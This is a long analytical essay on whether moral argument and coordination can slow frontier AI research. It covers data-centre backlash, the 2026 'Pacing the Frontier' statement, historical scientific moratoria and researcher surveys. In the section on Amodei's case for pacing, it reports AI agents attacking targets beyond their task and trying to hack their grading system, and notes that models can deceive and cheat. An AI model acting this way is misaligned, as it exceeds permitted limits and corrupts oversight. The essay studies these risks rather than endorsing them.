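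The blogger Andy Masley, who is himself worried about AI's dangers, reaches the same conclusion from a Gallup poll that asked opponents for their reasons in their own words. At most 27 per cent mentioned AI, and perhaps as few as 14. He attributes the backlash to years of news coverage about water and electricity.

*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* takes the opposite view, arguing that physical effects cannot be the real objection because data centres have become less popular than coal plants, which kill people through pollution. A poll by a consulting firm that advises AI companies also found that data centres had become a stand-in for anger about an AI future (Axios, *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash*, 2026). Only 8 per cent of the opponents in that poll knew of a data centre near their home (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026).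 But people can form strong views about a data centre's water use from the news, even if those views are wrong. Masley does find that AI data centres poll worse than ordinary ones, so dislike of AI probably contributes, though it does not explain the sudden rise in opposition.

The opponents' motive determines what would satisfy them. A town worried about its water may accept a data centre that recycles water, or may be content for it to be built elsewhere. Neither outcome would satisfy someone who thinks the research itself is wrong.

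Still, Grace argued that people can slow a technology without understanding it, since clumsy rules and general dislike obstruct it quite well. If so, the votes could matter a great deal. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. Irwin, Hashim and Ford's *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) reports that technology shares fell after the election on fears of a slower build-out. That looks like Miller's investment step, but the investors were reacting to expected delays and gave no sign of moral disgust.

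The stigma has not spread to the companies in the way Miller predicted, either. Masley cites polling in which only 5 per cent of Americans strongly disapproved of Google, 7 per cent of Microsoft and 8 per cent of Amazon, three of the companies building the largest data centres. If Americans regarded AI research as evil, they would presumably think worse of the companies that do it.

### Popular demand and careless campaigning

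Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected that regulation to slow AI would fail because voters, politicians and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. The Annenberg survey gives this some support. It found that 59 per cent of adults had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and that people expected its effect on medical research to be good by a margin of 41 points. If using AI makes people more favourable to it, disapproval may fade as AI spreads, although the survey cannot show whether use leads to approval or approval leads to use.

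Grace replies that societies regularly restrict things that create jobs and cure diseases, including medical research. The survey also found that 68 per cent of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can use today's chatbots heavily and still support limits, because they may not want much more capable ones next year. But their subscriptions pay for the next model, whatever they tell a pollster. If people disapprove but keep buying, their disapproval has to work through law, and AI must then compete with every other issue on the ballot.

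Campaigning can also damage the careful reasoning on which the moral case depends. Masley traces the claim that data centres had raised household electricity bills by 267 per cent to a wholesale price at one point on the grid in New York, near a nuclear plant that had recently closed. Politicians repeated the claim. A movement that wins with false numbers can lose its credibility when people check them. Stigma causes a related problem, because people who fear blame may condemn AI without considering whether it is dangerous, and may not distinguish safety researchers from other AI researchers. Byrnes feared that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites, and stop listening to them.

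Grace doubts that advocates must choose between campaigning and good relations with researchers. Many AI researchers already take the danger seriously, and in the surveys she cites, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 to 10 per cent. She also notes that the campaigners need not be the people who work with the laboratories. Avoiding the subject to keep the peace also harmed careful thought, because it led a whole community to dismiss slowing down without examining it.

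Her defence of clumsy obstruction is less convincing. Badly aimed rules may slow a field, but they could also build up the overhang that Patel warned of. Campaigners who want the delay to make AI safer therefore have to care which part of the work they stop, while people who are angry about their water bills have no particular reason to care about that.

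## Researchers and companies that would slow down together

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading AI companies had accepted that capability research might soon move too fast to control. They continued it anyway and said they did so because of their competitors. If they mean what they say, there is little point in shaming them, as Miller suggested, or in warning them about the danger again. They need reason to believe that their rivals would slow down too. On this view, moral argument matters mainly because it can make joint action possible.

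### What the July statement asks for

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, starts from the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will then advance beyond people's ability to understand or control them, so society "may need the option to buy time". It says nobody is buying time already because each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

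The signatories do not ask anyone to use those tools yet. They set no date or capability level at which a slowdown should begin, and they describe no particular tool. Their request covers only automated AI research, which is one of several ways to make models more capable. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

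In their individual comments, they disagree widely about whether a slowdown is needed. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, does not know whether one will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for it. His colleague Micah Carroll can imagine an urgent need for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

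The wording was loose enough for all three to sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the looseness was deliberate and wise, and he praises the choice of "pace" over "pause". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks the signatories gave up too much. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz prefers that wording too, but expects that many fewer people would have signed if the statement had included the word "stop".

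### Who signed

The number of signatories grew quickly, from 1,134 in a first-day copy of the list to 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*. The table gives the first-day signatures by employer. The shares of staff come from a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, and use staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share of staff |
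|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no figure |
| All others | 18 | no figure |

Google's share is the least reliable, because Trask seems to have counted signatures from the whole company but divided them by the number of staff at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Across the three companies he counted, about 4 per cent of employees had signed. The other 96 per cent did not necessarily disagree, since many had had only a day to consider it. The signatories were not all researchers, and included a recruiter and an account executive.

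The senior signatories matter more than the total number of signatures because they all have some influence over how their companies use computing power. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Anthropic's chief science officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, also signed, as did Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company.

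Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the list. The "all others" category, with 18 signatures, covered every remaining developer in the world, including all the Chinese ones. An American executive could therefore learn a good deal from the list about people at three or four rival companies, but almost nothing about people at Moonshot or DeepSeek.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff were therefore not opposing their managers, which one reader of Mowshowitz's post thought made the statement weaker. The reader argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. This one was aimed at a government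 that had little wish to share decisions about a military technology with international bodies.

### Common knowledge

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In game theory, a fact is common knowledge only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

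Suppose companies A and B would each slow down if they were at least 80 per cent sure that the other would. A is 90 per cent sure that B is willing. But even a willing B will slow down only if it trusts A to do the same, and A puts the chance of that trust at 80 per cent. A therefore sees only a 72 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.8) that B will slow down, and carries on. If B reasons the same way, both carry on, although both would rather slow down and neither is badly wrong about what the other wants.

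A private conversation only partly solves this. B's chief executive can tell A's that B is willing, but can't be sure that A believed it. A public list works better because every signatory can read it and knows that the others can too. If the list raised both of A's estimates to 95 per cent, A would put the chance of B slowing down at 90 per cent, and would slow down as well.

This works only if the companies would hold back when their rivals did. Axios called their situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. A company in that position that learned its rival was willing to stop would be more tempted to continue. Schulman's reasoning instead fits an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

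The July statement showed that more than a thousand people at competing companies took the possibility of a slowdown seriously and blamed competition for the speed of AI development. Not all of them were committed to slowing down. Schulman wrote of a "possible need" for mechanisms, and Ball had not decided whether a slowdown would ever be right. The statement was still useful because an engineer who had kept her worries to herself could see that the chief scientist shared them, although 267 of the first 1,134 signatories preferred to remain anonymous.

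Signing is also easy. Even a company that secretly intended to race would have a reason to encourage its staff to sign, because it would want its rivals to slow down. To trust one another, companies would need to make commitments that are hard to fake or that outsiders can check. Schulman wanted the laboratories to begin designing such mechanisms themselves, without waiting for the government.

### Amodei's case for pacing

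In July, Amodei had asked only for the ability to slow down, but in September he argued that the slowdown should begin. His two reasons were automated research and the attack by OpenAI's agents. The attack is harder to interpret, because Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The agents' behavior alarmed him. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the system that graded them.

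Amodei distinguishes between how capable a model is and how badly its goals diverge from its makers' intentions. The July agents were badly misaligned but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If later models are equally misaligned and far more capable, the same behaviour could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On this argument, the danger grows if capabilities improve faster than researchers can correct the models' behaviour, even if that behaviour gets no worse. He adds that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own.

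He does not want to stop altogether, because of AI's benefits and the danger of leaving it to authoritarian governments, but he calls building it too fast "reckless". He wants AI to be built slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast".

He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because current models can already deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which lets researchers study those faults directly. Looking for them in 2023 models was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

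His conclusion depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which he does not say. At the rates used earlier to illustrate Bostrom's model, two years of research would remove 75 per cent of the risk if it removed half the remaining risk each year, but only 19 per cent if it removed a tenth each year. "Greatly reduce" fairly describes only the first result.

Amodei also argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and 18 months of full-speed work away from some dangerous level of capability. If only the leader slows down and takes 30 months, the rival gets there in 21 months, nine months before the leader. If both slow down in the same proportion, the leader takes 30 months and the rival takes 35, so the leader's advantage grows from three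 months to five.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him on the day the essay appeared. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of them their chips, had disagreed two days earlier. The replies made the chief executives' views public, as the July list had done for their staff, and required just as little of them.

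### Doubts about the companies' motives

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, had long held that Anthropic's warnings served its business. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture happens when companies get the state to write or enforce rules for their benefit, often rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging startups.

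He later said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release new models or sell AI chips abroad. But he conceded that its motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to the conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). If so, he objects to what the rules would do, whatever Anthropic intends.

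Anthropic answers that the rules it supports spare small companies. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", The Decoder reported. In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the rules would exempt companies below a set level of revenue or training costs and apply only to the most advanced models, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026). Such exemptions would protect a startup that adapts existing models, but not one that grows large enough to challenge Anthropic.

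Some observers who distrust the industry still believe its leaders are sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of experience with corporate spin and concluded that Clark and Amodei were not faking. The July signatures are also evidence against a plot by one company, since more than half came from its competitors' staff. But they don't rule out a shared interest among the leaders, because companies that agreed to train new models less often could save a great deal on computing while still selling the old ones.

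Their opponents have commercial interests too. Four days before the July statement, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter defending models whose weights anyone can download. Willison recounts that the signatories argued that keeping advanced AI in a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Nvidia sells more chips if more people build and run models. Dismissing every argument about pacing that comes from someone with a commercial interest would leave few arguments on either side.

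In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who writes about technology and politics, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and Karpf writes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also observes that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise them when they get in its way.

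Amodei replied in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not. That mixed record supports Karpf, but it also supports the July signatories, who had written that companies under competitive pressure will not slow down alone. If good intentions give way to commercial pressure, companies need rules they cannot drop when following them becomes expensive. Karpf and the signatories disagree mainly about how much say the companies should have in writing those rules.

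### Doubts about whether it would work

Even if every executive were sincere, the companies might still be unable to coordinate. Karpf's best argument here concerns embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. A bank has to admit its supervisors, and the state can fine it heavily, whereas Anthropic would be choosing to admit evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Karpf quotes another critic who judges that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

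Pay is another difficulty. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for doing similar work beside Anthropic's engineers, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its books.

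Amodei's plan partly meets this objection, because he also asks governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf is therefore wrong to suggest that Amodei simply wants the industry to regulate itself. Until such a law exists, though, the evaluators depend on the company they evaluate, and rivals have less reason to believe what they report.

Sacks raised the most direct challenge the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the two companies that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it built. He also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026), who criticize the companies' market power, likewise call the request for an antitrust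 exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and propose their own way to structure safety talks.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because they usually leave customers worse off, and an agreement to delay better products is the kind it is meant to prevent. Sacks was therefore telling the companies to make an agreement while denying them the legal protection they might need for it. Amodei wrote only that "some forms of coordination" were legally challenging. Competitors don't need a waiver for other steps, such as sharing safety research or publishing their own limits. Each company can also slow down by itself, as Sacks recommended, but then it faces losing its position to competitors, which is the problem that made coordination attractive.

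Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Karpf also wants AI companies held liable, but would add strict regulation. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), his own summary of his article, he predicts that companies would slow down on their own if the law punished them severely whenever their products hacked websites. Liability has an advantage over a voluntary agreement because each company would have its own reason to be careful and would not have to trust its rivals.

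But courts award damages after the harm, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A developer that faces bankruptcy from a large accident has no further financial reason to avoid one ten times larger. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei accepts liability and wants regulation "in addition to" it. He also writes that obeying AI laws should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably not ask for these terms.

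China is the hardest problem for a slowdown among American companies. In July, Sacks used the strong performance of Moonshot's model Kimi K3 to argue that the United States could not risk slowing down, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). His advice to the companies in September is hard to reconcile with that argument, because if a slowdown required by law would let China overtake the United States, a voluntary one by the leading American companies would too.

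In the earlier example, a developer that started six months behind the leader and stayed outside the agreement would reach the dangerous level after 24 months, six months before the leader. American companies can therefore slow down together only about as much as their lead over China allows, unless they lengthen that lead or China joins them. Amodei relies partly on export controls to preserve the lead. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the years of safety work he expects, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. If China refused one and seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume work as slowly as they could without losing.

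## Whether researchers stop when they are persuaded

Some scientists have stopped doing dangerous work, and people who expect moral argument to succeed can name them. Others are curious, want credit, and continue with work they admit is dangerous, and people who expect moral argument to fail often cite them first. The important question for AI is why a whole field has sometimes held back, while at other times one person left and the work continued without them.

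### What scientists expect of one another

In a 1942 essay that became the standard account, the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science. Under communism, which later writers often call communalism, a discovery belongs to everyone, so the discoverer gets recognition but must publish. Universalism means judging a claim by the evidence, whatever the nationality, race or politics of the person making it. Disinterestedness requires scientists to put knowledge ahead of their own gain, and colleagues enforce this by checking each other's work. Organised scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement until the evidence is in and to exempt no belief from examination.

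The norm of communism conflicts most with restraint, because it makes secrecy a breach of duty. Universalism conflicts with some kinds of restraint, since letting only laboratories in trusted countries continue would treat scientists according to where they live. Disinterestedness is compatible with restraint, because a scientist who drops a promising line of work gives up personal gain. Organised scepticism can support either side, since a sceptic may require a demonstration of danger before stopping or of safety before continuing.

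None of Merton's four norms of science obliges a scientist to run a particular experiment. They mostly govern what happens to results, so they forbid concealing a finding but not declining to look for it. The pressure to look comes largely from competition for credit, which Merton analysed in a later essay on disputes over who discovered what first. If one researcher holds back alone, a rival makes the discovery anyway and gets the credit, but if everyone stops and restarts together, nobody falls behind their rivals.

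Leading AI companies have largely replaced the duty to publish with commercial secrecy, yet their capability research has not slowed. The norm of openness is therefore not the main reason the work continues there.

### Five cases from physics and biology

The table compares five occasions on which scientists held back or somebody asked them to.

| Case | Who asked | What stopped | How long | Why it ended |
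|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939 | Leo Szilard and a few colleagues | Publication of some results, but no experiments | A few weeks | A group in Paris refused and published |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | Nobody | Joseph Rotblat's own work on the bomb | For good | It did not end |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months | The Asilomar meeting replaced the halt with safety rules |
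| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | The US government | Federal funding for some experiments on three kinds of virus | Three years and two months | The government adopted a review process |
| Heritable gene editing, after 2018 | Scientists, ethicists and governments | Pregnancies from edited embryos | No set end | Most bans have no end date |

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realized in early 1939 that a chain reaction might be possible if a splitting uranium nucleus released more than one neutron. He feared Germany would use one to build a bomb. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris about withholding such results, and he persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to delay the papers from Columbia, their own university. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway in March, and in early April he turned down a formal request to withhold results. The Columbia papers then appeared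 too. On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split nucleus. Two days later, a pair of chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the prospect of a nuclear explosive.

Szilard continued the experiments himself but wanted them kept secret. His plan was fragile because one group's paper made everyone else's silence useless. A second attempt in 1940 worked better. The physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them, so the plan no longer relied on each author's judgement. Europe was also at war by then, which made the danger easier to believe. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

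Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944 because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up trying to build one, he left. In a 1985 essay he recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. The most common answer was that they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

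The same news about Germany persuaded Rotblat to leave, but most of the others stayed because they had other reasons to continue. The project tested a bomb less than seven months after he left. The authorities had asked him to tell his colleagues that he was leaving for purely personal reasons, which prevented him from persuading anyone else to follow.

Biologists achieved much more in 1974. Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. New methods were about to make such work easy for many laboratories. In July, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The letter also proposed an international meeting to decide what to do next.

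About 140 people attended that meeting at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They had mixed motives. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if someone fell ill, and they reached agreement the next day. Not everyone who had accepted the argument stayed persuaded. James Watson had signed Berg's letter but came to Asilomar wanting the halt lifted.

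In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new abilities to study them. After two teams made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt in January 2012, but the work did not resume for a year. In October 2014, after accidents in its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. This affected 21 projects, ten of which were later exempted by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The government could withhold money without convincing the scientists, but this could not stop work that others funded.

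An international summit of scientists agreed in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with heritable gene editing without better evidence of safety and broad public agreement. He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, went ahead in secret, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls with edited genes. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none of them raised a public alarm. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a moratorium. China jailed He that December. A 2020 survey of policies found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and that none explicitly permitted it. In several countries, researchers may still edit embryos in the laboratory.

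Some biologists have recently held back at a much earlier stage. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria. Kate Adamala, a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risk, though no rule required it. But such a cell was probably at least a decade away, so she had nothing to sell yet and no imminent discovery to lose.

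### What helped, and whether AI has it

Josh Thorsteinson, who has studied the recombinant DNA moratorium, doubts that a voluntary moratorium would work for AI. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he points out that molecular biologists in 1975 were few and mostly worked in the United States, while AI researchers are numerous and spread across the world. He adds that the DNA moratorium worked in the West but did not stop similar research in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

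Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so a halt to the largest training runs would need the consent of fewer organisations than Berg's letter did. A halt to research on better algorithms would need the consent of far more, because universities as well as companies can do some of that work with modest computing power.

Thorsteinson also notes that the biologists expected to resume within months, whereas he thinks an effective AI pause should last much longer, probably with no defined end. Expecting to restart made it easier to stop in 1974, because nobody had to change career and Berg's group could expect its competitors to be waiting too. A 14-day wait like Anthropic's has this advantage, but the years of delay that Lifland wants do not, because a researcher who gave up capability work for ten years would in effect leave the field.

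The 1974 moratorium could be short only because biologists had a remedy within reach. They already knew how to contain dangerous microbes, and they could breed weaker bacteria. AI companies have no comparable remedy for superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning it. A seven-month halt to AI capability research could therefore end with the main problem unsolved, and its participants would have to decide whether to extend it. Scientists do sometimes wait longer than they first promised, as the influenza researchers did when they extended their pause from two months to twelve.

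Restraint depended less on persuading scientists when their funder could require it. When the NIH issued rules for recombinant DNA in 1976, scientists who depended on its grants had to follow them, whether or not the case made at Asilomar had convinced them. Investors and customers pay for most frontier AI research, and many investors expect their returns to come from more capable models. These investors could still withhold money, as the NIH did, but they would give up their own profits.

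The last difference Thorsteinson identifies is the size of the reward. When Berg's letter appeared, nobody was selling products made with recombinant DNA. Genentech, the first company to build a large business on the technique, began in 1976, after the halt had ended. Gene editing suggests that commercial interest can return even to a field that has held back for years. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. AI companies already earn billions from their models, so they would have to stop while their business was succeeding.

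None of these fields gave up its central research either. In 1974 molecular biologists put off two kinds of experiment and carried on with the rest. Virologists lost funding for a small part of their work, and geneticists kept most uses of gene editing. Capability research is the main business of the frontier AI companies, so halting it would stop most of their researchers' work. The closest parallel to the 1974 pause would be a temporary stop to one line of work, such as letting models run AI research without supervision. The biological cases offer some hope for such a stop, but much less for a general halt.

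### What AI researchers believe

Most AI researchers consider a catastrophe possible but unlikely. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of their questions, which asked how likely it was that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, so a minority gave much higher figures.

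Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Many of these researchers therefore see a serious risk in a technology they expect, on balance, to do good, so they can accept the warning and still have a moral reason to continue.

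About 15 per cent of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The result is probably not due to people who worry about extinction being more likely to reply. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5 per cent.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes another objection. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most people who answer such surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis". That is a serious weakness for predicting what AI will do, but it matters less for predicting what researchers will do, since people act on mistaken beliefs as readily as on correct ones. But a number someone thinks up during a fifteen-minute survey may not reflect a conviction strong enough to make them give up their job.

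Researchers' answers look quite different when nobody suggests a danger to them. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) dates the survey to the summer of 2024 and reports that 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI. The response rate was only 4 per cent, by AI Impacts' account. One open question asked, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted the 3,718 answers by hand:

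| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% |

Karanam treats this result as a correction to headlines about extinction. It is consistent with the 2023 survey, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry most about fraud or unemployment. But it suggests a difficulty for moral campaigns against capability research, since nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use AI after it leaves the laboratory. Someone with that worry might support a rule against a harmful use but see no reason to stop building better models.

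Both surveys predate the rapid progress of 2026. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. If that difference holds more widely, company researchers, who are closest to the work, already take the danger more seriously than academics do.

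Opinion about the speed of AI progress may have shifted too. In an earlier version of the 2023 survey's results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two results come from different surveys, so they do not measure a trend. The newer figure also combines researchers who want somewhat slower development with those who want a halt.

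The choice of answers matters a great deal in such surveys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one that asked when "we should build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking). Two of the four answers were "Eventually, but not soon" and "Soon, but not as fast as possible". Both reject maximum speed, but a researcher who chose the second could work at a frontier company without contradicting that view. A researcher can also want the whole field to slow down without being committed to stopping alone.

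*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic who attended a safety meeting that October, describes how little such beliefs can affect behaviour. Some of the author's colleagues expect AI to surpass people in every cognitive task soon, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". This is one person's impression, but Rotblat noticed much the same at Los Alamos.

### Two resignations in 2026

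Mrinank Sharma led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic until he resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Northeast Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) adds that he saw danger in a series of "interconnected crises" as well as in AI. His resignation is weak evidence that an argument against capability research can make people stop, because he did not make that argument and he worked on safety. If anything, his departure shifted the balance of work at Anthropic away from safety.

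Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is much better evidence. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and gave recursive self-improvement as his reason for resigning. He was therefore doing capability research and stopped because of where he thought it was leading.

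Leaving also cost him money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares in Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry, but warning that both companies were endangering everyone probably wouldn't have made him richer.

Coxon thought OpenAI and Anthropic failed in different ways. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, OpenAI's staff have yet to be fully persuaded by moral argument, while many at Anthropic have been persuaded but carry on because they expect a less careful company to win if they stop. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up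 with its competitors, but that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped staff justify going ahead.

Two colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, supported his account without leaving. Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan quotes Coxon asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. This was easier than asking them all to resign, because they could answer while keeping their jobs, as many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had done in July. His question also gave the resignation an effect that Rotblat's could not have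 had, because Rotblat had left without telling his colleagues why.

### How much research a walkout would remove

A made-up example shows what resignations alone might do. Suppose that 10 per cent of a company's research staff leave, that the company replaces 90 per cent of them, and that each replacement is 80 per cent as productive as the person who left. The replacements then do 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, of the lost work. The company's output falls by

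0.10 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. A project that would have taken a year takes about ten days longer. These figures are an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones for a frontier company.

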